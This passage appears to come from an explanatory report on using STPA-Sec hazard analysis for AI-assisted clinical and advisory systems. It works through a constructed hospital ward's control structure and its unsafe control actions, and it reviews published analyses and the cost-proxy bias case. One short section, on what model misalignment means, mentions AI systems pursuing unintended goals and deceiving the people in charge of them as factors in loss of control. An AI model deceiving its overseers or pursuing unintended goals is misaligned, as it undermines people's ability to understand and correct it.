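The rule's weakness is that a person can approve everything without thinking. Nothing would happen on the ward without the clinician, but the formal answer is misleading if the clinician accepts every suggestion within two seconds. Kroll and Berzins argue that the number of people in the chain matters less than whether they can override individual decisions, will notice that the system has gone wrong, and can stop an unintended effect in time.

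### The ward's control structure

The table lists each controller on the ward, from most to least authority. The safety team that sets the threshold is part of hospital management.

| Controller | Acts on | Control actions | Feedback and other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital management | Both models | Sets the alert threshold; installs or refuses updates; withdraws the system | Number of alerts; reported faults |
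| Hospital management | Clinician and nurse | Sets staffing and the time limit for reviews; trains staff to use the system | Complaints; incident reports |
| Vendor | Both models | Trains the scoring model; writes the text generator's instructions; releases updates | Test results; faults the hospital passes on |
| Clinician | Patient | Orders tests and treatment; calls the critical-care team | Examination; record; nurse's reports; score, summary and suggestion |
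| Nurse | Patient | Adjusts oxygen; gives treatment | Readings; the patient's appearance |
| Scoring model | Text generator | Raises an alert, which starts a summary | Readings; laboratory results |
| Text generator | Clinician's screen | Displays a summary and suggested action | Alert; patient's record |

The patient has no row because the patient's condition is the process that everyone else is trying to control. This is a simplification, since patients can refuse treatment or press the call bell. The hospital and the vendor are side by side, joined by a contract. The two models are beside the clinician because neither can give the clinician an order.

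The vendor trains the scoring model on past patients, and the hospital trains its staff to interpret the alerts. Both kinds of training are control actions, as are setting the threshold and releasing an update, although none of them happens at a bedside and months may pass between one and the next. A carelessly set threshold can affect every patient on the ward, not just the one whose summary someone read carelessly.

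The analyst can see several problems on the map before looking for unsafe control actions. For instance, the nurse adjusts the patient's oxygen, but no arrow carries that adjustment to the scoring model. This is the gap in the specification from the earlier example.

Hospital management also lacks feedback on how many deteriorating patients the model misses, which the safety team needs to set the threshold sensibly. In the table, the team receives only the number of alerts and whatever people report. The VA had a similar gap. Thomas and colleagues found that the team maintaining the alerts mainly learned of a broken one when a clinician chose to submit a ticket, and clinicians are unlikely to submit a ticket about an alert they never knew they should have seen. The ward could close the gap by reviewing every patient who goes to critical care without an alert. This would add a feedback path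 that doesn't depend on anyone noticing a missing alert.

The clinician has no control action over either model. A clinician can ignore an alert but can't mark it as wrong or record that a review has already taken place. The VA's map does include alert overrides, but including them is not enough unless someone is responsible for acting on the data. According to Thomas and colleagues, clinicians overrode 85.1% of alerts, but a handful of rules dominate that figure, and several of those concern business processes rather than clinical care. Three or four people managed about 4,000 rules, and nobody at the VA had the job of working out the override rate for clinical alerts or fixing the worst rules.

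The scoring model has two controllers, the vendor and the hospital, and neither can see everything the other does. Suppose the vendor releases an update that raises most scores slightly, and the hospital leaves its threshold alone. In the earlier example, the model raised 116 alerts, 18 of them true. After the update, it might catch 19 of the 20 deteriorating patients but raise 147 false alerts. Clinicians would then have 166 alerts to check, 50 more than before (a 43% increase), to find one more patient. The vendor could still truthfully say that the model misses fewer patients, and the hospital that it changed nothing.

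Not installing an update can also be hazardous. Vendor-supplied rules made up about a third of the VA's catalogue, and the VA was several versions behind on some of them. Thomas and colleagues attribute this partly to the vendor not reliably telling the VA about new versions. On the ward's map, the arrow between the vendor and hospital management therefore needs a specific label, such as "notify of each change and its effect on scores", and somebody has to be responsible for sending the notice.

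Feedback to the vendor also raises a security problem. The vendor could improve the models if it could see how patients on this ward fared, but that feedback would carry patient records out of the hospital, which could lead to H-3 (records reaching someone not entitled to them). The analyst doesn't have to resolve this yet, but the map should show the feedback as an arrow so that SC-3 applies to it.

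### Where other analysts drew the line

Three public analyses of language systems have quite different boundaries. *Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Crombie and Byrne, 2023) covers more of the organisation around the software than the other two. Crombie and Byrne work at the Aerospace Corporation, which supports US space programmes. The system they analysed looks for problems that affect several of the corporation's customers, such as a shortage of supplies at a launch base. Line managers write weekly reports. One model picks out negative passages as possible risks, and another compares them across customers. If two passages have a similarity score of 65% or more, the system tags them for a person to review.

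Crombie and Byrne identified 13 control structures within an overall one and published two of them. In one, the chief engineer's office trains managers to report bad news and receives the number of negative items and their sources as feedback. In the other, a model developer adjusts the tuning criteria to reach a required false-positive rate, using the training results as feedback. The managers' loop is more revealing because a manager who leaves out a problem defeats the system before either model runs, and no test of the models' accuracy would show the omission.

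The overall structure ends with a list of potential risks and an evaluation of the results. It includes no controller who decides what to do about a launch-base shortage, although the system exists to alert executives to such problems. The wide boundary also made the analysis laborious. It produced 69 loss scenarios involving unsafe control actions, 86 other scenarios, and more than 100 mitigations for a tool that sorts weekly reports. (The subtotals for the 69 add up to 83, presumably because some scenarios fall under more than one heading.) For a second system, which finds faint objects in infrared images, Crombie and Byrne focused more on the technical design than on how people would develop it.

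*Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* (Schulker, 2024) focuses much more on the software. Its example is a system that answers questions about military planning orders, which can exceed 100 pages each. An embedding model turns text into numbers that a computer can compare, a retrieval agent uses those numbers to find relevant passages, and a language model writes the answer. Of the paper's 17 unsafe control actions, three belong to the embedding model, four to the retrieval agent, four to the language model and five to the system and its interfaces. In the remaining one, a human does not oversee the outputs.

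This boundary suited his purpose of finding which of the many available tests matter for a particular use. He compared the unsafe control actions with existing metrics and found that some classes of metric had no bearing on the losses. He also found that research on language models offered no help in measuring the cyber and information security risks.

But the loss he wants to prevent is a planning decision based on faulty information. He lists no unsafe control actions for the planner who makes that decision, or for the people who choose which orders go into the collection or remove an order that a later one has replaced. Schulker includes data curation and the retraining interval among the possible constraints, but names no controller responsible for either. His list of control actions also reflects where data flows more than who has authority. The embedding model passes numbers to the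 retrieval agent, but it doesn't supervise that agent or pursue a goal on its behalf. By the criteria of Leveson and Thomas, the arrow between them probably represents information, although treating it as a control action did prompt useful questions about late and missing output.

The document-retrieval example in the SERC slides, *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems* (Charnetzki and Pomales, 2025), builds on Schulker's work and extends the boundary to include the decision. It describes a chain of four steps for a fictional analyst: the analyst enters a query, the system generates an output, the analyst takes an action or makes a decision, and harm may occur. Charnetzki and Pomales attach safeguards to the links, such as access controls before the query, and ways to detect, correct or override a bad answer before the analyst relies on it. They built the chain as a reusable model because even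 experts found it slow and difficult to list hazards from scratch.

Including the decision changes what a tester looks for. Charnetzki and Pomales rated their six hazard scenarios for technical risk and mission impact, and only undetected poor output was high on both. Detection depends on the person as much as on the model, so they propose testing detection with users. Their questions about the scenarios include how users will judge whether an answer is good enough and whether the workflow requires users to approve it.

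Their chain, however, is a sequence of activities rather than a hierarchy of control, and it places nobody above the user. User training appears as a safeguard, but no controller provides it, and no feedback runs from the harm to anyone who could change the system. Applied to the ward, the chain would cover the moment when a clinician reads a misleading summary, but not the vendor's update or the threshold that the safety team set months before. An analyst would need to add the people who control them.

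## Unsafe control actions: the four categories and how to write them

The ward's map includes "orders treatment" among the clinician's control actions, but it can't show whether a particular order is dangerous, because that depends on which patient gets the treatment and when. In the third step of STPA-Sec, the analyst takes each control action in turn and looks for circumstances in which it would lead to a hazard.

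### What makes a control action unsafe

Leveson and Thomas define an unsafe control action (UCA) as a control action that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. The context is whatever makes the action unsafe, such as the patient's condition, an earlier action or a setting. Every UCA needs a context, because engineers would not have put an action into the design that was always unsafe.

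"Unsafe" means leading to a hazard on the analyst's list, so a UCA need not injure anyone. For example, if hospital management sends the vendor a file of patient outcomes that still contains patients' names, that is a UCA because it leads to H-3 (records reaching someone not entitled to them).

A UCA doesn't have to cause a hazard every time. Suppose an aircraft's automatic brakes come on during takeoff. The pilots may notice immediately, switch the automation off and take off normally. But if the brakes come on just after the aircraft passes the speed at which the pilots must commit to taking off, the aircraft may run off the end of the runway. Leveson and Thomas don't ask analysts to judge which outcome is more likely, since nobody wants the brakes to come on in either case.

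A UCA stays on the list even if a safeguard could prevent the harm. Pilots can brake by hand if the automatic brakes don't engage on landing, but the designers still want the automatic brakes to work. On the ward, a pharmacist who checks every order might catch a drug that the patient is allergic to, but the analyst would still list the order because the pharmacist may be off duty when it is placed.

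This rule tends to produce long, unranked lists. Under bad enough conditions, almost any delay on a hospital ward could lead to harm, and the definition doesn't help a team decide which UCA to deal with first.

### The four categories

Leveson and Thomas give four ways in which a control action can be unsafe, which they illustrate with the automatic brakes:

1. The controller does not give the action. The brakes do nothing after landing, although the pilots have armed them.
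2. The controller gives the action. The brakes come on during a normal takeoff.
3. The controller gives an action that could have been safe, but too early, too late or in the wrong order. The brakes come on too many seconds after touchdown.
4. The controller stops the action too soon or applies it for too long. The brakes release before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed.

The second category includes giving a control action with the wrong setting. For example, an aircraft's brakes may come on at the right moment but too weakly, or harder on one side than the other, which makes the aircraft turn.

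Leveson and Thomas call the four categories "provably complete". A controller either gives an action or doesn't, and an action it gives may be wrong for the context, come at the wrong time, or last too long or not long enough. This completeness applies only to the categories, not to the contexts an analyst lists under them. An analyst could fill in every category for "calls the critical-care team" and still miss the night when the team is already busy on another floor, so the contexts have to come from people who know the ward.

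A category can contain several UCAs or none. The fourth applies only to actions that last for some time. Leveson and Thomas mark it "not applicable" for a crew that switches off the brake control unit, because flicking a switch has no meaningful duration. If the crew leaves the unit off for too long, the analyst will find that problem under the action of switching it back on, which the crew did too late or not at all.

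### The five parts of a UCA

A complete UCA has a source (the controller), a type (one of the four categories), a control action, a context, and a link to at least one hazard. "The automatic brakes brake during a normal takeoff" contains the first four parts, and the analyst adds the hazard's number in square brackets. The order of the parts doesn't matter much.

Most mistakes involve the context. One is to replace it with the result, as in "the automatic brakes brake, resulting in a collision". An engineer can't design against that, because it doesn't specify when the brakes should stay off. The ward's equivalent would be "the clinician orders a treatment that harms the patient", which is true of any bad order and doesn't help the clinician recognize one beforehand.

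Another mistake is to put the controller's belief in the context. Leveson and Thomas say that the context must state the true condition. "The clinician does not call for help when they wrongly believe that the patient is stable" breaks this rule and covers only one reason for not calling. A clinician might also know that the patient is getting worse but assume that a colleague has already called. If the analyst writes "while the patient is deteriorating", the UCA covers both cases, and the wrong belief becomes one of the causes to look for in step four.

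The rule raises a difficulty for systems that advise, because the true condition, such as whether a patient is deteriorating, is often what the system is supposed to help someone find out. The analyst can still write the UCA, since that only requires describing a possible situation. But if the hospital later wants to know how often the UCA happens, someone has to go back through the records and decide which patients were deteriorating at the time, and clinicians may disagree about some of them.

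### The ward's unsafe control actions

The table gives five UCAs for the ward, which is a constructed example, as are the cases that follow.

| | Category | Unsafe control action | Hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCA-1 | Not given | The clinician does not call the critical-care team while the patient is deteriorating | H-4 |
| UCA-2 | Given | The clinician orders the suggested treatment when the patient has a contraindication to it | H-2 |
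| UCA-3 | Too late | The scoring model raises the alert after the time for effective treatment has passed | H-1, H-4 |
| UCA-4 | Stopped too soon | The clinician ends close monitoring before the patient is stable | H-1 |
| UCA-5 | Given | Hospital management raises the alert threshold while the ward has no other reliable way to find the patients who will lose their alerts | H-1 |

UCA-1 doesn't fit any of the three hazards from step one. A clinician may examine a patient within the ward's time limit, which rules out H-1, and then decide not to call anyone. H-2 doesn't apply either, because it covers only unnecessary treatment. According to Leveson and Thomas, a UCA that leads to none of the listed hazards may be a sign that the list is incomplete. The analyst therefore adds H-4, "a patient does not get the treatment that their condition calls for in time", which leads to L-1 (harm to a patient).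 Its constraint, SC-4, is that patients must get that treatment in time.

UCA-4 also requires a small change to the map. The label "Orders tests and treatment" was too vague to show that the clinician can start and stop close monitoring of a patient, such as readings every 15 minutes, so close monitoring now has its own label. Since none of the five UCAs leads to H-3, the analyst still has to go through the control actions that involve patient records, including the transfer of outcomes to the vendor.

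All five UCAs can happen without any component failing. In UCA-1, for example, the patient may be one of the two in 20 whom the model's specification allows it to miss. The clinician sees the patient on an ordinary round, finds them sitting up and talking, and reasonably decides to wait.

In UCA-2, a contraindication is a fact about the patient that makes a treatment dangerous. For example, the text generator might suggest giving fluids through a drip to a patient who has both low blood pressure and severe heart failure, and who may not be able to cope with the extra fluid. Every statement in the summary is true and the suggestion is on the approved list, but the specification didn't require the summary to mention heart failure.

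UCA-3 can result from the timetable for taking readings. If nurses take them every four hours and a patient starts to deteriorate ten minutes after one set, the next set is three hours and 50 minutes away. When those readings arrive, the model raises its alert within a minute, as specified, but for some illnesses the alert comes too late. In UCA-4, the patient's readings have been normal for two hours because of a drug whose effect lasts three hours.

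UCA-5 might even look like an improvement. In the earlier figures, the model raised 116 alerts per 1,000 patients, of which 18 were true. The safety team might raise the threshold so that the model catches 80% of the deteriorating patients instead of 90%, but raises no alert for 95% of the others. The clinicians would then get 65 alerts, of which 16 would be true. That is 44% fewer, and the share of true alerts rises from 15.5% to almost 25%. The number of deteriorating patients without an alert doubles from two to four, but management receives no count of them.

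Lowering the threshold would also be unsafe while clinicians already have more alerts than they can check, so a full analysis would list that case.

*STPA Applied to Health Information Systems*, a set of slides from the Veterans Affairs study, lists a real counterpart to UCA-5 that occurs far from the bedside. In this UCA, the health IT team does not create an alert for patients who have been on a drug for a set time without the laboratory test that guidelines call for.

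Leveson and Thomas write UCAs for people in the same form as UCAs for software. *An STPA Primer* (2013), an earlier guide to the method, points out that people don't fail at random as hardware can, because what they do depends on their circumstances. Writing "clinician error" in the table would be of little use because it leaves out those circumstances.

The analyst can then invert each UCA into a constraint on its controller. UCA-3 becomes "the scoring model must raise the alert while treatment can still work." Someone has to put a number on that deadline, and Leveson and Thomas leave "TBD" in their own examples until someone can. Writing the constraint also shows that the model can't satisfy it alone. The model can't respond to readings that nobody has taken, so the hospital may have to change how often nurses take them.

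Inverting UCA-1 is less informative because it produces a constraint that every clinician on the ward already accepts: "The clinician must call the critical-care team while the patient is deteriorating." The hospital learns what to change only when the analyst finds out why a clinician might not call.

### Timing and duration for a piece of text

It is fairly clear how an alert can come too late, but the summary that follows it fits less easily into the third and fourth categories, because the text generator writes it once and then stops. An analyst might mark duration "not applicable", as Leveson and Thomas do for the switch.

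That would be a mistake on this ward, because the control action is to *display* the summary, which has a duration. The display can end too soon if a second patient's summary replaces the first before the clinician has read it. It can also last too long. A summary written at 2 p.m. may recommend repeating the readings in an hour. If it is still on the screen at 4 p.m., after a worrying blood result has arrived, it describes the patient as they were two hours ago. The analyst could instead treat "display the summary" and "remove the summary" as separate actions without a duration. The old summary would then come under the third category, because the system removes it too late. Leveson and Thomas accept either approach, because the analyst finds the same problems either way.

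"Too long" here refers to time, not the amount of text. A summary with too much text for the clinician to read before the next patient needs attention belongs in the second category, as does braking too hard.

A summary can also appear too early. The text generator starts when the score passes the threshold, which may be ten minutes before a laboratory result that would change the suggestion. Waiting for the result would make the summary more complete but could make it too late. The analyst should list both UCAs and leave the choice for the design stage, where there may be a better answer than a delay, such as showing the summary at once and marking it as out of date when the result arrives.

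The wrong order is a problem when one suggestion depends on another. If the system suggests an antibiotic before it suggests a blood test for infection, the drug may make the test unreliable. A summary that puts the one alarming result at the end has a fault in its content rather than its order, because the whole text reaches the screen at once.

The categories are hardest to apply to the content of text. Leveson and Thomas suggest checking whether an action is insufficient, excessive or in the wrong direction, which suits brake pressure or a dose of insulin. But an analyst can't use those checks to tell whether an accurate summary is misleading, and has to specify the context instead. "The text generator displays a misleading summary" is too vague to design against, but a tester could look for "the text generator displays a suggestion to repeat the readings in an hour while the patient is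 deteriorating [H-4]".

### Testing the examples from Las Vegas

Harguess and Ward list three examples of unsafe control actions in the abstract for their BSides talk. By the definition above, one is close to a UCA and the other two are better described as causes.

The first is "AI-generated outputs that bypass validation". Displaying an output can be a control action, so this could become a UCA, but it lacks a hazard and a clear controller. On the ward, it could mean that the text generator displays a suggestion before anything has checked it against the patient's record, or that a checking program doesn't block a suggestion that conflicts with the record. The second version needs a controller that checks suggestions, and the ward's map doesn't have one, so an analyst who tries to write this UCA properly will discover that nobody has that responsibility.

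*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) has a clearer example of the same kind. It applies STPA to tools that use a language model for hazard analysis, and goes through the four categories for each controller. One problem it finds is that the tool emails a report while validation errors remain unresolved. That description includes an action and a context that anyone can verify, and the tool's "export gate" controller is an obvious candidate for the source.

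A suggestion that nobody has checked may still be good. Strictly, the unsafe control action is displaying a suggestion that is wrong for the patient, and the missing check explains why nothing stopped it. This stricter wording seems better for the ward, because a hospital could comply with "never display an unvalidated suggestion" by installing a check that looks only at the format of the text.

The second example, "feedback delays in time-sensitive scenarios", is a cause. Leveson and Thomas list late feedback among the reasons why a controller's picture of the process may be wrong. Thomas and colleagues also put "unused, delayed, and missing feedback" first among the systemic factors in their report on the Veterans Affairs system. A blood result that arrives an hour late could lead to UCA-1, because the clinician doesn't yet know how ill the patient is.

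Harguess and Ward could reply that this depends on the map. A late alert looks like late feedback to the clinician, but the hospital ward's table lists it as UCA-3 because the analysis treats raising an alert as a control action. If they meant something similar, their example would be a UCA once they named the controller and the action, though a late laboratory result would still be a cause of a UCA.

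The third, "interface design failures that erode operator trust", is two steps away from a UCA. The design affects what the clinician thinks of the system, which may later affect what the clinician does. It could be rewritten as a UCA by the vendor, higher up the map, who could release a screen design that doesn't show which readings led to an alert. But it would still need a hazard, and a loss of trust isn't always bad. More than five of every six alerts on the ward are false, so a clinician who trusts each one a little less may have an accurate view of the system.

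The label affects what people fix, even though the abstract goes on to trace its examples to further causes. Suppose the hospital records "the interface erodes trust" as the unsafe control action and inverts it to get the constraint "the interface must not erode trust." A team redesigns the screen, clinicians report in a survey that they trust it more, and the hospital closes the item. The model still misses the same patients, so UCA-1 can still happen to them. UCA-2 may have become more likely, because clinicians who trust the suggestions more may check them less.

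If the hospital starts from UCA-1 instead, distrust is one of several possible reasons for not calling the critical-care team. Others might include a missing alert, a late blood result or a clinician who is busy elsewhere. The hospital can then ask whether a single change, such as letting nurses call the critical-care team directly, would address more than one of these reasons.

A team can also make the opposite mistake of listing UCAs without looking for their causes, which leaves it with a set of instructions to do better. Harguess and Ward's examples at least point to things that somebody could change.

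### UCAs in three AI systems

People who build products with machine-learned parts seldom look for hazards in advance, according to *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025). Shalaleh Rismani, Roel Dobbe and AJung Moon wrote the guideline in *From Silos to Systems* partly for those people. They call it PHASE, for Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems, and they developed it by applying the steps in Leveson and Thomas's handbook to three systems:

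- An early warning system under development in the Netherlands uses linear regression to predict late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection, in infants born too soon. A clinician makes the decisions.
- A Canadian research project uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to set insulin doses in an artificial pancreas. Nobody approves each dose.
- Text-to-image models help artists make storyboards for videos.

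Rismani led the analyses. For the sepsis system, she met the developers and worked mainly from a published paper. For the insulin system, she met regularly with two researchers, and for the image models she ran eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants. She divided each system into three parts, such as preparing the data, building the model and using it, and drew a control diagram for each part. Her co-authors reviewed the results, and she checked the hazards against other research and with experts.

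The study found nine UCAs in preparing the sepsis data, 12 in developing the model and 12 in clinical use. For the image models, it found 22 in preparing the training data, 16 in combining the model with its filters and nine in an artist's use of the product. So 38 of the 47 image-model UCAs arise before an artist uses the product. The counts depend on how many control actions the analyst examined in each part, so they don't measure where harm is most likely. The clinical UCAs for sepsis are predictions, because the system was running in the background and clinicians weren't acting on its output.

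Rismani and colleagues concluded that the third step needed little modification for AI. They identified three trends in the UCAs. The most common UCAs were "functional" ones, in which a controller malfunctions, as when an insulin pump doesn't release the required amount. Others came from poor design decisions or misuse, as when a developer sets the threshold of a safety filter so that harmful images get through. The rest came from poor communication or coordination between teams. For instance, developers may receive safety requirements that are incomplete or too close to a deadline to act on.

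These trends are a useful reminder to look beyond the model, but they mostly describe why a UCA happens. Giving too little insulin is a UCA of the second category whether the pump malfunctioned or its designer chose the wrong limit. By the handbook's rule, that difference belongs in step four. The prominence of "functional" UCAs could also lead readers back to looking for malfunctions, a habit STPA is supposed to break.

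The four categories did need interpretation. Rismani and colleagues found that whether an action came too late, or lasted too long, often depended on the social setting rather than on technical timing. Braking in an aircraft is too late after a certain number of seconds. In the image case, the team responsible for ethical and legal requirements acts too late if it delivers its rules for filtering the training data after the product team has gone ahead without them. That deadline depends on the launch schedule, so moving the launch would change which actions count as late.

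The guideline classifies incorrect control actions inconsistently. It first puts "providing the incorrect control action" in the second category, as the handbook would, but a few lines later, in its questions for analysts, it groups incorrect actions with actions the controller doesn't provide. The two classifications can lead to different remedies. If a language model gives wrong advice and the team treats it as missing advice, they may add the right advice without removing the wrong advice from the screen.

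The guideline's worked example is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The control action is a judge entering data, and the example marks both timing and duration "not applicable". Duration probably doesn't apply, but timing might. If a court overturns one of the defendant's convictions the day after the judge enters the record, the data will be out of date by the hearing. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to recheck every "not applicable" for this reason. The example's context, that the judge enters the required data, also repeats the action instead of giving a condition that would make it unsafe.

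In the UCAs for clinical use of the sepsis system, the physician may fail to order a blood test, order one unnecessarily, or order one too early or too late. The warning system may miss an infant at high risk, raise a false or late alarm, or issue too many alerts. Rismani and colleagues drew two versions of this control structure. The alarm is feedback in the first, where physicians can choose whether to use the system, and a control action in the second, where the hospital requires them to use it. Their list includes UCAs for the alarm, so it fits the second version.

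"Too many alerts" is the hardest of these to place in a category because it doesn't describe anything wrong with a particular alert. The analyst can solve this by including the earlier alerts in the context. For the ward, the UCA could be that the scoring model raises an alert while the clinician already has more alerts than they can check within the time limit [H-1]. But if the new patient is deteriorating, withholding the alert in that same context is also a UCA. The model can't avoid both UCAs, however accurate it is, so the hospital has to provide another clinician or some way to decide which patient can wait.

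## When the model does not match the situation

The hospital can see from the list of UCAs what must not happen on the ward, but not why a competent clinician would do any of it. In the fourth step of STPA-Sec, the analyst works backwards from each UCA to its causes. The causes of UCA-4 are far from obvious, because a clinician who ends close monitoring before the patient is stable has probably looked at the readings and seen nothing wrong.

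### Where the causes can lie

The analyst looks for causes in five parts of the control loop. The table gives a constructed example of each for UCA-4.

| Where the cause lies | How the patient could lose close monitoring too soon |
|---|---|
| The controller's decision rule | A ward procedure lets monitoring end after two hours of normal readings, and the clinician follows it |
| The controller's process model | The clinician believes that the patient has recovered |
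| Inputs and feedback | An abnormal blood result reaches the record an hour late |
| The path from the order to the patient | The clinician orders monitoring to continue, but the record drops the order when the patient changes beds |
| The controlled process | The nurse comes every 15 minutes as ordered, but the patient is away having a scan |

The decision rule determines which action a controller chooses, given its model of the situation. The rule is code in software and a mix of training, procedures and experience in a person. In the last two rows, the clinician makes the right decision, so there is no UCA, but the patient still goes without monitoring. An analyst who asked only why people make bad decisions would miss both cases.

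Each row is only the beginning of a loss scenario. "Late blood result" doesn't explain why the result was late, and nobody can prevent the delay without knowing that. Listing causes one at a time also hides cases where several individually harmless facts combine to cause a loss, and it makes the analysis much like an FMEA.

Harrington (2025), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems*, a master's thesis at MIT, describes a newer way of organizing the search, which Thomas proposed in 2024. The analyst writes exactly four broad scenarios for each UCA and then looks for the reasons behind them:

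1. The controller has correct information and takes the unsafe action anyway.
2. The controller's information does not adequately show the state of the process.
3. The controller gives a safe instruction, but the process receives an unsafe one.
4. The process receives the safe instruction but behaves as if it had not.

The first two can be hard to tell apart. Suppose every reading on the clinician's screen is accurate, and the drug chart, on another page of the record, shows that the patient has had a drug that will soon wear off. If the analyst counts only the readings as the clinician's information, that information was inadequate, and the hospital might redesign the screen. If the chart counts too, the information was correct and the clinician didn't use it, which suggests a problem with training or workload. Because the analyst has to write both scenarios, the hospital will consider both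 remedies.

### What model misalignment means

Wrong process models matter a great deal in advisory systems because advice works by changing what somebody believes. Harguess and Ward call this problem "model misalignment", a mismatch between the model a controller acts on and the real state or purpose of the process.

AI researchers usually use "misalignment" differently, to mean that an AI has goals its makers did not intend. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) connects the two ideas by listing what a person in charge of an AI can misunderstand about it. The AI's goals are one entry, alongside its capabilities, its past behaviour, updates to it, deception, and changes in the process it deals with.

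Either problem can occur without the other. Someone who knows that an AI is pursuing the wrong goal has an accurate model of it, though the goal is still a serious concern. The ward's scoring model, a formula that turns readings into a number, has no goals in any meaningful sense, but a clinician can still misunderstand it.

The two ideas are most similar when a model's training target differs from its purpose, such as when a vendor trains it to predict something other than what the hospital wants to know. A researcher who works on AI goals would recognize this problem, but the analyst can describe it without attributing a goal to the model. The analyst can also find out who chose the target and why.

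### Whose model is wrong

On the ward, the mismatch may be in what the scoring model has learned, what the clinician believes, or what the designers assumed about how people would use the system.

The scoring model represents whatever patterns helped it predict the outcome in its training data. It stays the same until the vendor retrains it, and it can't represent a fact that was never among its inputs.

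The clinician has beliefs about the patient and about the AI, such as what the score takes into account. Harrington, who calls a person's process model a mental model, notes that a programmer can make a program use all the data it receives, but people can attend to only some of what is in front of them. What they attend to depends on what stands out and where experience has taught them to look. The clinician may therefore have the wrong mental model even when every relevant fact is on the screen. People also respond differently to the same information depending on their goal, so a clinician who is trying to free a nurse may react to a low score differently from one who isn't.

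The designers' assumptions are harder to see because ward staff may not know about them. For example, the vendor may have assumed that whoever reads the score will also check the drug chart. If the clinician assumes that the score already accounts for the patient's drugs, each relies on the other to consider them and neither does.

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to the sepsis, insulin and image systems and found causes of both kinds. They report that users often had an incorrect mental model of the AI, and that feedback was missing between development teams, such as those that build a model and those that assemble its data. A third recurring cause was new or changing capabilities, which they consider unique to AI systems. That claim may be too strong, because an update to ordinary software can also change what it does without users noticing.

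### Four kinds of mismatch

Once analysts know whose model is wrong, they still need to find out how it is wrong. It helps to distinguish four kinds of mismatch, any of which could occur on the ward.

A model with a proxy target predicts a measurable stand-in for what people want to know. Hospital records rarely show that a patient was deteriorating at a particular hour, but they do show when a patient moved to critical care. Suppose the vendor trained the scoring model to predict those moves. Some past patients got worse but could not be moved because critical care was full, so they count in the training data as patients who did not deteriorate.

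When context is missing, a relevant fact doesn't reach the model, though the target may be right. On the ward, one such fact is how much extra oxygen a patient is breathing.

A good model can perform worse when conditions change, even if no one has altered it. If the ward starts taking patients straight from surgery, many of them will have a fast pulse because they are in pain. A model trained on other kinds of patients may score them too high.

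Finally, people can misunderstand a correct output. A clinician might take the absence of an alert to mean that the patient is well, when it means only that the score is below the threshold the safety team chose.

### A falling score

The constructed scenario for UCA-4 combines missing context with a misunderstood output. A patient has readings every 15 minutes because of a high risk score. At 2 p.m. a nurse gives a drug that returns the patient's pulse and blood pressure to normal. The drug does not treat the underlying illness, and its effect lasts about three hours. The score falls from 35% to 4%.

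That fall is correct, in the sense that the score still means what the vendor said it would mean. Suppose 1,000 past patients had the same readings and laboratory results as this one:

| | Patients | Deteriorated in the next few hours | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had not just had the drug | 950 | 19 | 2% |
| Had just had the drug | 50 | 21 | 42% |
| All | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |

The drug is not one of the model's inputs, so the model can't separate the two groups. Its best estimate for anyone with these readings is 4%, and an auditor who compared its scores with patients' outcomes would find them accurate. But this patient has just had the drug, and more than half of the patients who deteriorated came from that small group.

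At 4 p.m. the clinician sees two hours of normal readings, a low score and no alert, and ends close monitoring. These are really one sign of recovery that looks like three, because the model calculates the score mainly from the readings and raises an alert only when the score is high. The situation fits two of Harrington's templates for finding scenarios. In the first, the controller believes that several inputs come from different sources, when an error in one would affect them all. In the second, the controller has seen the same input before but doesn't realize that it can correspond to more than one state of the system.

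The drug wears off at 5 p.m. The ward has gone back to taking readings every four hours, so the next set is due at 8 p.m. The patient could deteriorate for three hours without anyone reviewing them (H-1).

Several explanations fit this sequence, and they call for different remedies. The clinician may have started work at 3 p.m. without hearing about the drug, which is a wrong belief about the patient and suggests a problem with the handover. Or the clinician knew about the drug but thought that the score allowed for it. The hospital could correct that belief by putting a note on the screen, or the vendor could make it true by adding the drug to the model's inputs. A third possibility is that the clinician understood all of this and followed a procedure that lets monitoring end after two normal hours. (Someone might also have falsified the readings, which calls for a separate analysis of deliberate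 causes.)

The hospital could require close monitoring to continue until the drug has worn off and the next readings are normal. If the record also reminded the clinician that the patient had received the drug, this rule would deal with all three explanations without any change to the model. It would also add at least an hour of readings every 15 minutes for each treated patient, and the ward may not have enough nurses to take them.

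### An algorithm that predicted cost

The care-management algorithm among the hundred incidents that Walsh and Schulker reviewed is an unusually well-documented real case of a proxy target. Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra appointments and help from dedicated nurses. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to decide who would benefit most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (*Science*, 2019), using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients from 2013 to 2015.

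The algorithm used one year's insurance claims to give each patient a risk score for the following year. Its inputs included age, diagnoses, drugs and past costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment and referred those above the 55th to their primary care doctor, who considered whether the programme would help. Obermeyer and colleagues found that only 1.3% of the sample was in the programme, so a score in the top 3% evidently did not guarantee a place, although Walsh and Schulker describe the top group as automatically enrolled.

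The score was supposed to reflect medical need, but the manufacturer had trained the algorithm to predict each patient's costs. It predicted them well for both Black and white patients. Among patients with a median score, later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. Anyone who checked the predictions against actual costs would have found little sign of racial bias.

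When Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with patients' health, they found that Black patients were more ill than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. The scores predicted cost accurately but underestimated how ill Black patients were, because hospitals and insurers spent $1,801 less a year on them than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The study suggests reasons such as difficulty with transport, the demands of work and child care, lower trust in the health system, and how doctors perceive Black patients.

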